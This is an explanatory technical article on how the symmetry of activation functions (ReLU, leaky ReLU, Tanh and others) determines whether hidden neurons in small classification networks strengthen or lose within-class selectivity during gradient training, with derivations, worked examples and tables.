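# How the symmetry of the activation function decides whether single neurons learn differences within a class

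## What it means for a neuron to be selective within a class

Each neuron in an artificial neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function, called the activation function. In a network that sorts inputs into classes, a neuron has intra-class selectivity if it responds differently to inputs that share a label. Suppose a network learns from pictures of cats, dogs, cars and trucks that are labeled only "animal" or "vehicle". One neuron may come to respond similarly to cats and dogs, while another may respond to cats but hardly at all to dogs, even though both have the same label.

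Which kind of neuron appears depends on the activation function. In *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained small networks on a task of this kind with two common activation functions: ReLU, which is zero for negative sums and rises in a straight line for positive ones, and Tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. The Tanh neurons came to follow the labels, and their differences within a class shrank. Some ReLU neurons instead strengthened the within-class preferences that their random starting weights had given them. Alleman and colleagues attribute this difference to symmetry, since ReLU goes flat on only one side and Tanh on both. The remaining questions are why the far ends of a curve should decide what a single neuron encodes and whether the rule holds outside small networks and simple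 tasks.

### A network with one hidden layer

The smallest network that shows the effect has a single layer of neurons, the hidden layer, between input and output. An input x is a list of N numbers. Each hidden neuron has N weights of its own, which together form its weight vector w, and it computes the sum w·x by multiplying every input number by the matching weight and adding up. This sum, z, is the preactivation. It is positive when x points broadly the same way as w, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when they point apart. (Most networks also add a constant to the sum, the bias.) The neuron then applies its activation function f, and f(z) is its response. The output g adds up the responses of all M neurons, each multiplied by a readout weight a:

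g(x) = a1 f(w1·x) + a2 f(w2·x) + … + aM f(wM·x)

A positive output stands for one class and a negative output for the other, so the sign of a neuron's readout weight determines which class the neuron supports. A ReLU neuron can only push the output towards that class, because its response is never negative. A Tanh neuron can also respond negatively, which pushes the output towards the opposite class.

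Training starts from random weights, whose typical size is the initialisation scale. A loss function measures the network's errors. For two classes, the usual choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·g(x))), where y is +1 or −1 according to the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the output g(x) is large and has the right sign, and it grows roughly in proportion to the output's size when the sign is wrong. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss over the training examples, moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers it fastest, and repeats. In the limit of vanishingly small steps, called gradient flow, the weights follow a smooth path given by dw/dt = −∂L/∂w, where L is the average loss. Much of the theory uses this limit.

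The learning rule depends on the activation function through its slope, f'(z). A small change in w changes the neuron's response in proportion to that slope, so an input does not change the neuron's weights if the curve is flat at that input's z.

In their main experiments, Alleman and colleagues fix every readout weight at +1 or −1 and train only the weights into the hidden layer, so each neuron supports the same class throughout training. This is a simplification, but they report essentially the same behaviour when they also train the readout weights.

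### Four clusters and two labels

In their basic task, Alleman and colleagues draw four cluster centres, x1 to x4, at random from a normal distribution, and make each training example by adding random noise to one of the centres. Examples from the clusters around x1 and x2 get the label 0, and examples from the other two get the label 1, so the labels don't distinguish between the two clusters within a class.

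Random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly equidistant, so x1 is about as far from x2 as from x3 or x4. Four clusters can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the distances between inputs give no reason to prefer any of them. If a trained hidden layer represents x1 and x2 similarly, that similarity came from the labels.

Two kinds of direction in input space describe what a neuron has learned here. The inter-class axis, x1 + x2 − x3 − x4, separates the labels. An intra-class axis, x1 − x2 or x3 − x4, separates two clusters with the same label. A neuron's weight vector has some component along each. For a neuron that supports the class of x1 and x2, the interesting one is x1 − x2, because such a neuron stays nearly indifferent to the contrast between x3 and x4. (In this analysis x1 and x2 count as the positive class in spite of their label 0. Swapping the labels reverses every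 sign and changes nothing else.)

If the four cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a ReLU neuron with w = x1 + x2 has preactivations 1, 1, 0 and 0 at the centres. It responds equally to both clusters of its class, with w·(x1 − x2) = 0, so it has no intra-class selectivity. A neuron with w = x1 has preactivations 1, 0, 0 and 0. It responds to only one of the clusters, with w·(x1 − x2) = 1, so it has intra-class selectivity.

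A correct classifier can use either kind of neuron. Two neurons with weights x1 + x2 and x3 + x4 and readout weights +1 and −1 give the output +1 at x1 and x2 and −1 at x3 and x4. Four neurons, one for each centre, with readout weights +1, +1, −1 and −1, give the same four outputs. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) contrast these two designs for any number of clusters. They call the first feature averaging because each weight vector points in the direction of the average of the centres in its class.

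The two networks behave differently away from the centres. The shortest change to the input x1 that brings the output down to zero has length 0.5 for the averaging network and about 0.58 for the network with one neuron per cluster. In the averaging network, shifts along all four centre directions combine to lower the output. In the other network, the neuron for x2 is already at zero, so moving the input further away from x2 doesn't lower the output. This advantage is small with four clusters, but Li and colleagues show that with k clusters, and with biases that keep each neuron at zero for all clusters but its own, the shortest such change can be longer by a factor that grows like the square root of k.

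Neither the labels nor the complete function a network computes determines which neurons it will have. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) compares ReLU networks that give identical outputs for every possible input, and shows that the patterns of similarity between inputs in their hidden layers can be almost uncorrelated. One easy way to produce such a case is to add neurons whose readout weight is zero, since these respond to inputs but contribute nothing to the output. Explaining why a network reaches one solution rather than another requires looking at the training process, which the slope of the activation function affects.

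A neuron can be selective in its weights without being selective in its responses. A ReLU neuron with preactivations of −1 at x1 and −3 at x2 responds to neither, and a Tanh neuron with preactivations of 3 and 6 gives nearly equal responses of 0.995 and 0.99999. Alleman and colleagues follow the weight vectors along the two axes during training, and they also test how well a linear classifier can recover various groupings of the clusters from the hidden layer's responses.

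What a hidden layer keeps about its inputs affects its usefulness for later tasks, as well as its robustness to small changes in the input. A layer that has merged cats and dogs is a poor starting point for telling them apart, but spread within a class can also make later tasks harder. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) links learning from a few examples to how tightly each class clusters along the directions that matter for the decision. The question also matters for recently renewed attempts to explain large models one neuron at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models mostly have short, accurate descriptions. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at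 once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### The shapes of six activation functions

The simplest activation function is the linear one, f(z) = z. A network built only from linear neurons can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so this function is useful mainly as a baseline.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is max(0, z). Its slope is 0 for negative z and 1 for positive z. The graph bends at zero, where the slope is undefined and software picks a value. Leaky ReLU has the same bend, but for negative z it equals αz, so its slope there is small but not zero. The value of α is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Hammad's (2024) survey *Deep Learning Activation Functions*.

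Tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 as z increases and passes through the origin, where it is almost straight. Its slope, 1 − Tanh²(z), is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1 when z is zero and falls toward zero on both sides. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is also S-shaped, but it rises from 0 to 1 and crosses the vertical axis at one half. Its slope is a wider bell with a peak of one quarter. Tanh is the sigmoid compressed horizontally by a factor of two, doubled in height and then lowered by 1.

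Clipped ReLU, min(max(z, 0), 1), is 0 when z is negative, equals z from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger z. Alleman and colleagues use it as a test case because it combines ReLU's bend at zero with Tanh's flat ends.

A function saturates where its graph is flat. Hammad distinguishes hard saturation, where the slope is exactly zero beyond some point, from soft saturation, where the slope only approaches zero. ReLU saturates hard on the left, clipped ReLU hard on both sides, and Tanh and the sigmoid softly on both sides. In practice, soft saturation can also stall learning. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, count a neuron as saturated once its slope falls below 0.001, which happens at preactivations of about ±4.1 for Tanh and ±6.9 for the sigmoid. They study networks that must keep learning as their data change. After sudden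 rescalings of the preactivations, networks with Tanh or sigmoid neurons failed to recover from saturation in about half of the runs, compared with about 13% for leaky ReLU and its variants. Lillo and Cheney classify leaky ReLU as "one-sided", which can mislead because its slope never drops below α, so strictly it saturates on neither side.

### Three symmetries

"Tanh is symmetric and ReLU is not" is true in three different senses, and they do not always go together.

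A function is odd if f(−z) = −f(z), which means its graph is unchanged by a half turn about the origin. Its slope is symmetric about zero if f'(−z) = f'(z). It has two-sided saturation if it flattens out at both extremes. Differentiating the definition of oddness shows that every smooth odd function has a symmetric slope, but a function with a symmetric slope need not be odd. For example, the sigmoid satisfies f(−z) = 1 − f(z), so it is an odd function plus one half. It is not odd because of the added constant, but its slope is still symmetric because the constant's derivative is zero.

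| Function | Odd about zero | Slope symmetric about zero | Saturates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | yes | yes | nowhere |
| ReLU | no | no | on the left |
| Leaky ReLU | no | no | nowhere |
| Tanh | yes | yes | on both sides |
| Sigmoid | no | yes | on both sides |
| Clipped ReLU | no | no | on both sides |

Theiss and colleagues classify activation functions by symmetry, which makes the contrast in slopes exact. Tanh and the sigmoid each equal a constant plus an odd function, so their slopes at z and −z are equal. ReLU equals an even function, one with f(−z) = f(z), plus a straight line, and can be written as |z|/2 + z/2. Its slopes at z and −z add up to 1, because the slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. If a neuron's preactivation is 2 at one cluster and −2 at another cluster of the same class, Tanh has a slope of about 0.07 at both, while ReLU has a slope of 1 at the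 first and 0 at the second.

Saturation matters for a different comparison, between a cluster to which the neuron responds strongly and one to which it responds weakly. At preactivations of 3 and 0.5, ReLU has a slope of 1 in both cases, tanh has slopes of about 0.01 and 0.79, and clipped ReLU has slopes of 0 and 1. A network that starts from very small weights has all its preactivations near zero, so only the activation function's shape near the origin matters until the weights have grown.

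## How one neuron's weights move, and why a linear network ignores differences within a class

Applying the chain rule to the loss gives a short formula for how one neuron's weights move. Setting the activation function's slope to 1 everywhere in this formula gives the linear case, which is the baseline for judging what ReLU and Tanh add.

### From the loss to the update

Each training example has an input x_i and a label y_i, which is 1 if the input comes from the clusters around x1 and x2 and 0 if it comes from the other two. Under the logistic loss, the network's estimate of the probability that the label is 1 is ŷ_i = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x_i))). Differentiating the loss shows that a small rise in the output g(x_i) lowers the loss at the rate y_i − ŷ_i, which is called the output error.

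The neuron contributes a·f(w·x_i) to the output. If its weights change by a small amount Δw, its preactivation changes by Δw·x_i, and its contribution changes by a·f'(w·x_i) times as much. The steepest way down for this example is therefore along x_i itself. Adding up all the examples gives the update that Alleman and colleagues analyse:

Δw = Σ ε_i f'(w·x_i) x_i, where ε_i = a(y_i − ŷ_i)

A step size multiplies the whole sum, but it affects only the speed, so it can stay out of the formula.

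Because the last factor is x_i, each example moves the weights only towards or away from its own input. The factor ε_i determines the direction and strength of this movement. If the neuron's readout weight is +1, ε_i is positive for examples near x1 and x2 and negative for examples near x3 and x4; if the readout weight is −1, the signs are reversed. The size of ε_i is close to 1 when the network's output is far from zero with the wrong sign, one half when the output is zero, and close to 0 when the output is far from zero with the right sign.

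The slope f'(w·x_i) scales each example's contribution according to where its preactivation falls on the curve. With a fixed readout weight, the slope is the only factor that depends directly on the neuron's own weights. Two clusters with the same label and error can therefore affect the neuron differently only if the slopes at their preactivations differ.

### Why each neuron follows its own path

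The other neurons affect the update only through ŷ_i. The same holds for other loss functions. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) note in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that the neurons of a two-layer network interact during training only through the residual, the gap between target and output at each input. The residual is one number per training example, however many neurons there are.

Alleman and colleagues remove even this link with two simplifications. They freeze the readout weights at +1 or −1, and they assume that the network performs about equally well on all inputs. If e is the common size of the error, a neuron that supports the class of x1 and x2 has the values e, e, −e and −e for ε at the four centres. Training shrinks e but leaves the pattern alone. They justify the assumption by the symmetry of the task, in which no cluster has a special role. The update becomes:

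Δw = e [f'(w·x1) x1 + f'(w·x2) x2 − f'(w·x3) x3 − f'(w·x4) x4]

Everything inside the brackets depends only on this neuron's weights. The rest of the network can change e, but a smaller e slows the neuron without changing its path. Each possible weight vector therefore has an arrow showing where a neuron with those weights goes next. All neurons with readout weight +1 follow the same field of arrows from different random starting points, and neurons with readout weight −1 follow that field with every arrow reversed.

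Without the assumption of equal errors, the neurons still share a field, but it changes during training. *Global Convergence of Second-order Dynamics in Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) describes the neurons as particles moving in a shared, time-varying potential that depends on all their positions. Alleman and colleagues' simplification in effect fixes the directions of the field's arrows.

This is most accurate at the start of training. If the initial weights are small, the output is close to zero for every input, so every ŷ_i is close to one half and the errors have nearly equal size. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) shows that the directions of the neurons' weight vectors evolve almost independently of one another during this early phase. According to Kunin and colleagues, the independence ends once a neuron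 has grown large enough to change the residual.

Freezing the readout weights is a bigger departure from ordinary practice. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider it less realistic than their own assumption that the readout weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. Alleman and colleagues tested the effect of freezing by comparing readout weights that were initialized randomly and then trained, random weights that were frozen, and weights frozen at ±1. The hidden layer's geometry developed in essentially the same way in all three cases.

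This is partly because the readout weight multiplies the whole sum in the update formula. As long as the readout weight keeps its sign, training it changes how fast the neuron moves for a given set of errors, but not in which direction. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) show in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* that the sign stays the same in ReLU and leaky ReLU networks under gradient flow if each readout weight starts with an absolute value at least as large as the length of its neuron's weight vector. Training the readout weights can still let some neurons grow much faster than others, which matters when the initial weights are very small.

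### The two axes and the linear neuron

With labels of +1 and −1, the inter-class axis x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. It is proportional to the covariance between input and label. If the four centres are perpendicular and equally long, this axis and the two intra-class axes, x1 − x2 and x3 − x4, are also perpendicular, so a neuron's weights can move along one without moving along the others. Random centres nearly meet these conditions in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two centres typically has a magnitude of about 0.1.

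A linear neuron has f' = 1 everywhere, and its update is:

Δw = e (x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)

Every arrow in the field now points the same way, along the inter-class axis, whatever the neuron's current weights are. Noise around the centres averages out of the sum if the errors do not depend on it. For perpendicular centres of equal length, Δw·(x1 − x2) = 0, so the weights do not move along x1 − x2. A linear neuron therefore keeps the preference between x1 and x2 that its random starting weights gave it. Alleman and colleagues attribute any movement along an intra-class axis to nonlinearity.

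The preference fades in relative terms because it stays the same size while the weights' component along the inter-class axis keeps growing. It fades more the more the weights grow compared with their initial size. If training moves the weights only slightly, a linear neuron can end up about as selective within a class as it was at the start.

Linear networks behave the same way when the readout weights are also trained. Yang and colleagues give each input two binary properties, such as shape and colour, and solve exactly how a linear network trains on squared error with a penalty on large readout weights. They split the hidden layer's representation into three modes, one for shape, one for colour and one for the combination of the two. Each mode grows at a rate proportional to its strength in the targets. If the targets contain only shape, the colour and combination modes, which make up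 the whole difference between a red square and a blue square, keep their initial strength.

Yang and colleagues also measure how closely the direction from circles to squares for red shapes matches the direction for blue ones. In their setting, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is (S − C)/(S + C), where S is the strength of the shape mode and C is that of the combination mode. If both start at 1 and S grows to 99 while C stays at 1, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.98. By this measure the representation then looks almost purely label-based, even though it has kept all of its initial within-class differences.

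In linear networks that start from small weights, this turn towards the labels happens before the loss has visibly fallen. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, trained both layers on squared error and studied whitened inputs, which vary equally in every direction the data cover. With these inputs, the first-layer weights grow only along the direction that predicts the target. They line up with it after a time of about 1/s, where s is the strength of the relation between input and target. The loss starts to fall later, at about (1/s)·log(s/σ²), where σ is the initialisation scale. With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, these times are about 1 and 9.

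In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) find the same order of events when the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs all grow large together. For very small initial weights, the directions line up while the loss is still at its starting value. The network then learns the relations between inputs and outputs, starting with the strongest. This supports assuming equal errors in the single-output linear baseline, since the weights settle on a direction while the errors are still close to their initial values.

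### A worked example

Let the four centres be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let the errors stay constant, with ε equal to +1 at x1 and x2 and −1 at x3 and x4. Taking the dot product of the update with each centre leaves a separate equation for each preactivation z_i = w·x_i:

dz_i/dt = ε_i f'(z_i)

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property of perpendicular inputs, with trained readout weights. A neuron's preactivation on each input changes in proportion to the network's error on that input, the neuron's readout weight and the slope of the activation function at that preactivation. Other inputs affect this change only by altering the network's weights and errors.

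Suppose a neuron supporting the class of x1 and x2 starts with a preactivation of 0.5 at x1, −0.5 at x2 and 0 at the other two centres. Its weight vector is 0.5x1 − 0.5x2, which lies entirely along an intra-class axis. If the neuron is linear, the preactivations at x1 and x2 rise by 1 per unit of time, and those at x3 and x4 fall at the same rate.

| Time | At x1 | At x2 | At x3 and x4 | Difference between x1 and x2 | Angle to the inter-class axis |
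|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 90° |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 19° |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −3 | 1 | 7° |

The difference between x1 and x2 stays at 1. At the start, the neuron's weights encode only this difference, and by time 3 the weight vector points almost exactly along the inter-class axis.

Assuming constant errors is less restrictive than it seems, because if all the errors shrink together, the neuron passes through the same states more slowly. Time in the table therefore measures the error accumulated so far. Under the logistic loss, the errors approach zero without reaching it, so the weights of a network that can separate the classes keep growing, but more and more slowly. Under squared error, the weights stop growing once the network fits its targets, so the initial preference makes up a fixed fraction of the final weights.

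### Unequal errors and correlated clusters

Errors become unequal when a network learns some inputs before others. If the output is 2 at x1 and 0 at x2, the errors under the logistic loss are about 0.12 and 0.5. The preactivation of a linear neuron with readout weight +1 then rises about four times as fast at x2 as at x1, so the update leaves the inter-class axis. But all linear neurons with that readout weight receive the same update, because it does not depend on their own weights. A neuron that preferred x1 loses some of its preference, and one that preferred x2 becomes more selective. The network's outputs at x1 and x2 become more similar, but the differences between these neurons remain.

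In nonlinear networks the inequality can be large and lasting. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how examples contribute less to the gradient once a network classifies them correctly using one quickly learned feature, which can prevent the network from learning other features. Town and colleagues trained six ReLU neurons from small initial weights on 64 perpendicular inputs. The loss stayed almost level for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the network fitted another group of inputs. Between drops, some inputs had almost no error left while others had hardly improved, so a fixed field of arrows cannot describe the whole run.

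When clusters are correlated, a linear neuron's responses to two clusters of the same class can change by different amounts, even if the errors are equal. Suppose that x1 and x3, which have different labels, have a dot product of 0.5, and that the four unit vectors are otherwise perpendicular. The neuron still moves along x1 + x2 − x3 − x4, but this direction is no longer perpendicular to x1 − x2. The preactivation at x2 rises by 1 per unit of time, but the preactivation at x1 rises by only 0.5, because moving away from x3 also means moving partly away from x1. If they start at 0.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, they reach 2 and 2.5 at time 3, so the neuron now responds more strongly to x2 than to x1, even though it is linear.

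The errors do not stay equal in this case either, because the outputs at x1 and x2 grow at different rates. Atanasov and colleagues show that when inputs are correlated, the first-layer weights of a linear network first line up with the covariance between input and target, and must later turn towards the solution of the task. In the example above, with targets of +1 and −1, the weights first point along x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 and finally along 2x1 + x2 − 2x3 − x4. The final direction gives equal responses to x1 and x2, so the difference caused by the correlation disappears as the network fits the task.

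The inter-class axis vanishes if the cluster centres lie at the corners of a square, with x1 and x2 at opposite corners, because x1 + x2 then equals x3 + x4. With equal errors, the four terms of a linear neuron's update cancel and its weights do not move. This is consistent with the fact that no linear function can separate these two classes. A nonlinear neuron can still learn, because the slope of its activation function differs between inputs. In this task, Alleman and colleagues found only intra-class selectivity in both ReLU and Tanh networks.

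## How ReLU strengthens a within-class preference and Tanh weakens it

A linear neuron keeps its initial preference between x1 and x2 because both clusters always pull on its weights with the same strength. With ReLU or Tanh, the strength of each pull depends on the neuron's preactivation at that cluster. Alleman and colleagues explain the consequences in words and with vector-field plots. The numbers below are calculated from the worked example's equation, dz_i/dt = ε_i f'(z_i), not measured in their networks. The slope of ReLU or Tanh replaces the constant 1, and the starting point and assumptions are unchanged.

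| Neuron | Time | At x1 | At x2 | At x3 and x4 | Difference between x1 and x2 | Angle to the inter-class axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 90° |
| Linear | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −3 | 1 | 7° |
| ReLU | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 72° |
| ReLU | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 | 65° |
| Tanh | 1 | 1.06 | 0.43 | −0.80 | 0.63 | 16° |
| Tanh | 3 | 1.55 | 1.33 | −1.45 | 0.22 | 3° |

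The preactivations at x1 and x2 obey the same equation because the two clusters share a label, and they differ only in where they start. The lower one therefore reaches each value a fixed delay after the higher one, and the difference between them is the distance the higher one covers during that delay. In a linear neuron the speed is constant, so the difference is too. In a Tanh neuron the higher preactivation slows down as the curve flattens, so the difference shrinks. In a ReLU neuron, if the lower preactivation starts below zero, it never moves, so the delay is infinite and the difference keeps growing as the higher one rises.

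### ReLU: one cluster drops out of the update

The neuron in the example is active at x1, meaning its preactivation there is positive, so the slope is 1 and the preactivation rises from 0.5 to 3.5. At x2 the slope is 0, so the network's remaining errors on that cluster don't change this neuron's weights, and the preactivation stays at −0.5.

Alleman and colleagues attribute the specialisation to ReLU being flat on only one side. Only inputs that bring the neuron above its threshold change its weights, which breaks the symmetry between two clusters that would otherwise have pulled the weights equally. The process reinforces itself, because each step towards x1 raises the preactivation at x1 and keeps the slope there at 1.

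This effect depends only on the signs of the starting preactivations. A neuron that starts at 0.01 for x1 and −0.01 for x2 reaches 3.01 and −0.01 at time 3, so the difference grows from 0.02 to 3.02. In this calculation, the effect persists even when the initial weights are very small.

The neuron still learns something about the labels, because a step along x1 moves it along both the inter-class axis and x1 − x2. Its angle to the inter-class axis falls from 90° to 65° by time 3, but it can't fall below 60°, the angle between x1 and that axis.

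These results do not depend on equal errors, because only the signs of the errors affect which clusters drop out. Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, study nearly the same network, with small random initial weights, fixed readout weights of two opposite values and the logistic loss. For perpendicular inputs, they prove that if a ReLU neuron's preactivation starts negative at an input, it never changes there, whatever the input's label. If it starts positive at an input of the class that the neuron supports, it stays positive and grows. Their proof covers gradient descent with finite steps and allows errors to differ between inputs.

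*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves the same freezing in a different setting, with gradient flow, squared error, very small initial weights and readout weights that also learn. A negative preactivation stays negative here too, because ReLU's slope, which is zero for negative inputs, multiplies the preactivation's whole rate of change.

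### Four ways for a ReLU neuron to start

A neuron that supports the class of x1 and x2 can start out active at both clusters, at only one of them, or at neither.

If a ReLU neuron starts active at both x1 and x2, both preactivations rise by 1 per unit of time, so the difference between them stays the same, as in a linear neuron. A ReLU neuron that starts at 0.9 for x1 and 0.1 for x2 therefore does not strengthen its preference. The preference strengthens only if the two clusters lie on opposite sides of the threshold.

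If the neuron starts active only at x1, it becomes a detector for x1, as in the example. If it starts active only at x2, it becomes a detector for x2 in the same way.

If a neuron starts inactive for both clusters of its own class, inputs from that class don't change its weights. Inputs of the opposite class can still change them until the neuron is inactive for those inputs too, and then it stops learning. Its weights may still differ along x1 − x2, but this difference has no effect on the hidden layer's output because the neuron responds to neither cluster.

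If the initial weights come from a normal distribution that treats every direction alike, the signs of the preactivations at perpendicular inputs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a fact that Kou and colleagues also use. All four cases are then equally likely, so a quarter of the neurons start active at both clusters, a quarter at neither, and half at exactly one. Among the neurons that respond to their own class at all, two thirds are therefore on the way to preferring one cluster. With k clusters in a class, a fraction 1 − 2^(1−k) of all neurons start active at some but not all of them. This fraction rises from 50% for two clusters to 75% for three and about 94% for five.

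Assuming equal errors hides a detail of Kou and colleagues' proof. In the long run, all neurons that are active at an input of their own class gain the same amount there, and this amount is inversely proportional to the number of such neurons. Suppose that, out of 100 neurons supporting the class, 40 start active at x1 and 60 at x2. Each of the 40 then gains 1.5 times as much at x1 as each of the 60 gains at x2. A neuron that is active at both clusters ends up with a mild preference for x1, because fewer neurons contribute to classifying it. This preference comes from the network as a whole, not from the neuron's own starting weights.

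### When a silent cluster comes back

The freezing is exact only for perpendicular inputs. If x1 and x2 have a dot product of 0.1, each unit of movement along x1 raises the preactivation at x2 by 0.1, even though x2 contributes nothing to the update. A preactivation that starts at −0.5 reaches zero at time 5. The neuron is then active at both clusters, and the difference between its preactivations there stays at 5.5. If the dot product is −0.1, the preactivation at x2 sinks further below zero and the neuron's preference becomes more secure.

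For nearly perpendicular inputs, Kou and colleagues prove that once a ReLU neuron is active on an input of its own class, it stays active on that input, and it may become active on others in the class. They leave open whether the full set of inputs that activate the neuron eventually stops changing.

Correlations between inputs can also activate a neuron that starts inactive on its whole class. Min and colleagues study neurons that start active at every input of the opposite class and at none of their own. Such a neuron either becomes inactive for all inputs or becomes active at some input of its own class, in which case it later joins the neurons that serve that class. The second outcome requires inputs that are not perpendicular. For example, if x1 points partly away from x3, pushing the weights away from x3 raises the preactivation at x1.

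Noise around the cluster centres blurs the threshold too, since some examples of a cluster can lie above it when the centre lies below.

### Why the opposite class pushes only as far as zero

Inputs near x3 and x4 have errors of the opposite sign, so they lower the neuron's preactivation at their own centres. If a ReLU neuron's preactivation at x3 starts at 0.8, it falls by 1 per unit of time and stops at zero at time 0.8, because ReLU's slope is 0 for negative preactivations. A linear neuron's preactivation would keep falling, reaching −2.2 at time 3.

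How a preactivation behaves at exactly zero depends on the slope assigned to ReLU there. Boursier and colleagues show that, for gradient flow, a slope of 0 is the only choice that guarantees a solution for all times, so a preactivation that has fallen to zero stays at zero. Kou and colleagues set the slope to 1. With finite steps, the preactivation then lands slightly below zero and stops changing. The choice hardly affects the neuron's response, which is zero in both cases.

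ReLU therefore affects differences within the two classes unequally. An upward pull moves an input further into the region where it affects the weights, while a downward push moves it out. For a neuron with readout weight +1, the difference between x1 and x2 can grow without limit, but the difference between x3 and x4 can never grow. If x3 and x4 both start positive, both end at zero. If only one starts positive and the other negative, the positive one falls to zero and the difference shrinks. This fits Alleman and colleagues' observation that such a neuron continues to respond nearly equally to x3 and x4.

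### Leaky ReLU: the ignored cluster slowly recovers

Leaky ReLU has a slope of α instead of 0 below the threshold, so the preactivation at x2 in the worked example rises at the rate α and reaches zero at time 0.5/α. This takes 5 units of time with α = 0.1, the same as with a correlation of 0.1 between the clusters, and 50 units with α = 0.01.

Until then the neuron behaves much like a ReLU neuron, and the difference between the clusters grows to 5.5 for α = 0.1 and to 50.5 for α = 0.01. Afterwards both preactivations rise at the same speed, so the difference stays constant but makes up a shrinking share of the weights.

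Kou and colleagues prove that this recovery happens in general when the inputs are nearly perpendicular. After a certain number of steps, every leaky ReLU neuron has a positive preactivation at every input of the class it supports and a negative one at every input of the other class. Their theorem requires the initial weights to be small in proportion to α. This makes sense given the time 0.5/α, because with a smaller slope an input must start closer to the threshold to recover soon. If the direction of a neuron's weights settles, it matches that of a weighted sum of the inputs in the neuron's own class, minus α times a weighted sum of the inputs in the other class. When α is small, this is close to feature averaging.

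The stable rank measures how nearly parallel a set of weight vectors is. It is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths divided by the largest sum of their squared components along any single direction, so it equals 1 if all the vectors are parallel. For leaky ReLU neurons that support the same class, the stable rank approaches 1. For ReLU neurons trained on many perpendicular inputs, it approaches about 2, because each neuron keeps its own random half of the inputs. In a simulation with 10 training inputs in 784 dimensions, the stable rank fell faster, and to lower values, for larger α.

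*Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022) reports a compatible result for gradient flow. When inputs are nearly perpendicular, the hidden layer's weight matrix approaches a rank of at most two, enough for only one direction per class. The resulting network separates the classes with a linear boundary.

These statements apply to very long training. The worked example measures time as accumulated error, and Kou and colleagues show that the weights grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. A recovery that needs 50 units of time can therefore take far longer than any practical run. As a result, a leaky ReLU network with a very small α may look like a ReLU network when training stops, even though its eventual limit is different.

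### Tanh: the weaker cluster catches up

Because Tanh's slope peaks at zero, a cluster of inputs pulls hardest on a neuron's weights when the neuron barely responds to it, and only weakly when the neuron already responds strongly, whether positively or negatively. According to Alleman and colleagues, neurons lose strong within-class preferences because the updates push the weights mainly towards inputs in the class that don't yet produce a strong response.

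In the worked example, the preactivations at x1 and x2 start at 0.5 and −0.5. These are equally far from zero, so the slope of Tanh is 0.79 at both, and the preactivations at first rise at the same rate. At time 0.54, the preactivation at x2 crosses zero, where the slope is 1. By then the preactivation at x1 has reached 0.85, where the slope is only 0.52, so the preactivation at x2 is rising nearly twice as fast and catching up.

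An exact solution shows that the difference must keep shrinking from here. The slope of Tanh, 1 − tanh²(z), equals 1/cosh²(z), where cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2. At a speed of 1/cosh²(z), a preactivation needs cosh²(z) units of time per unit of distance. Adding up this time from 0 to some value a gives:

G(a) = a/2 + sinh(2a)/4, where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2

G(a) is the time a preactivation takes to climb from 0 to a, and it is negative for negative a. So for every cluster in the neuron's own class, G(z) rises by exactly 1 per unit of time, wherever the preactivation started.

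G(0.5) is 0.54 and G(−0.5) is −0.54, so the delay between x1 and x2 is a constant 1.09 units of time. But G gets steeper away from zero, rising by about 1 per unit of a near a = 0 and by about 5.5 near a = 1.5, so the same difference in G corresponds to a smaller and smaller difference in preactivation. At time 3, G is 3.54 for x1 and 2.46 for x2, which puts the preactivations at 1.55 and 1.33. By time 30 they differ by only about 0.02, while in a ReLU neuron with the same start they would differ by 31.

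The responses converge even faster, because they also pass through the flat part of the curve. The neuron's responses to the two clusters start with opposite signs, at 0.46 for x1 and −0.46 for x2, and are 0.91 and 0.87 at time 3.

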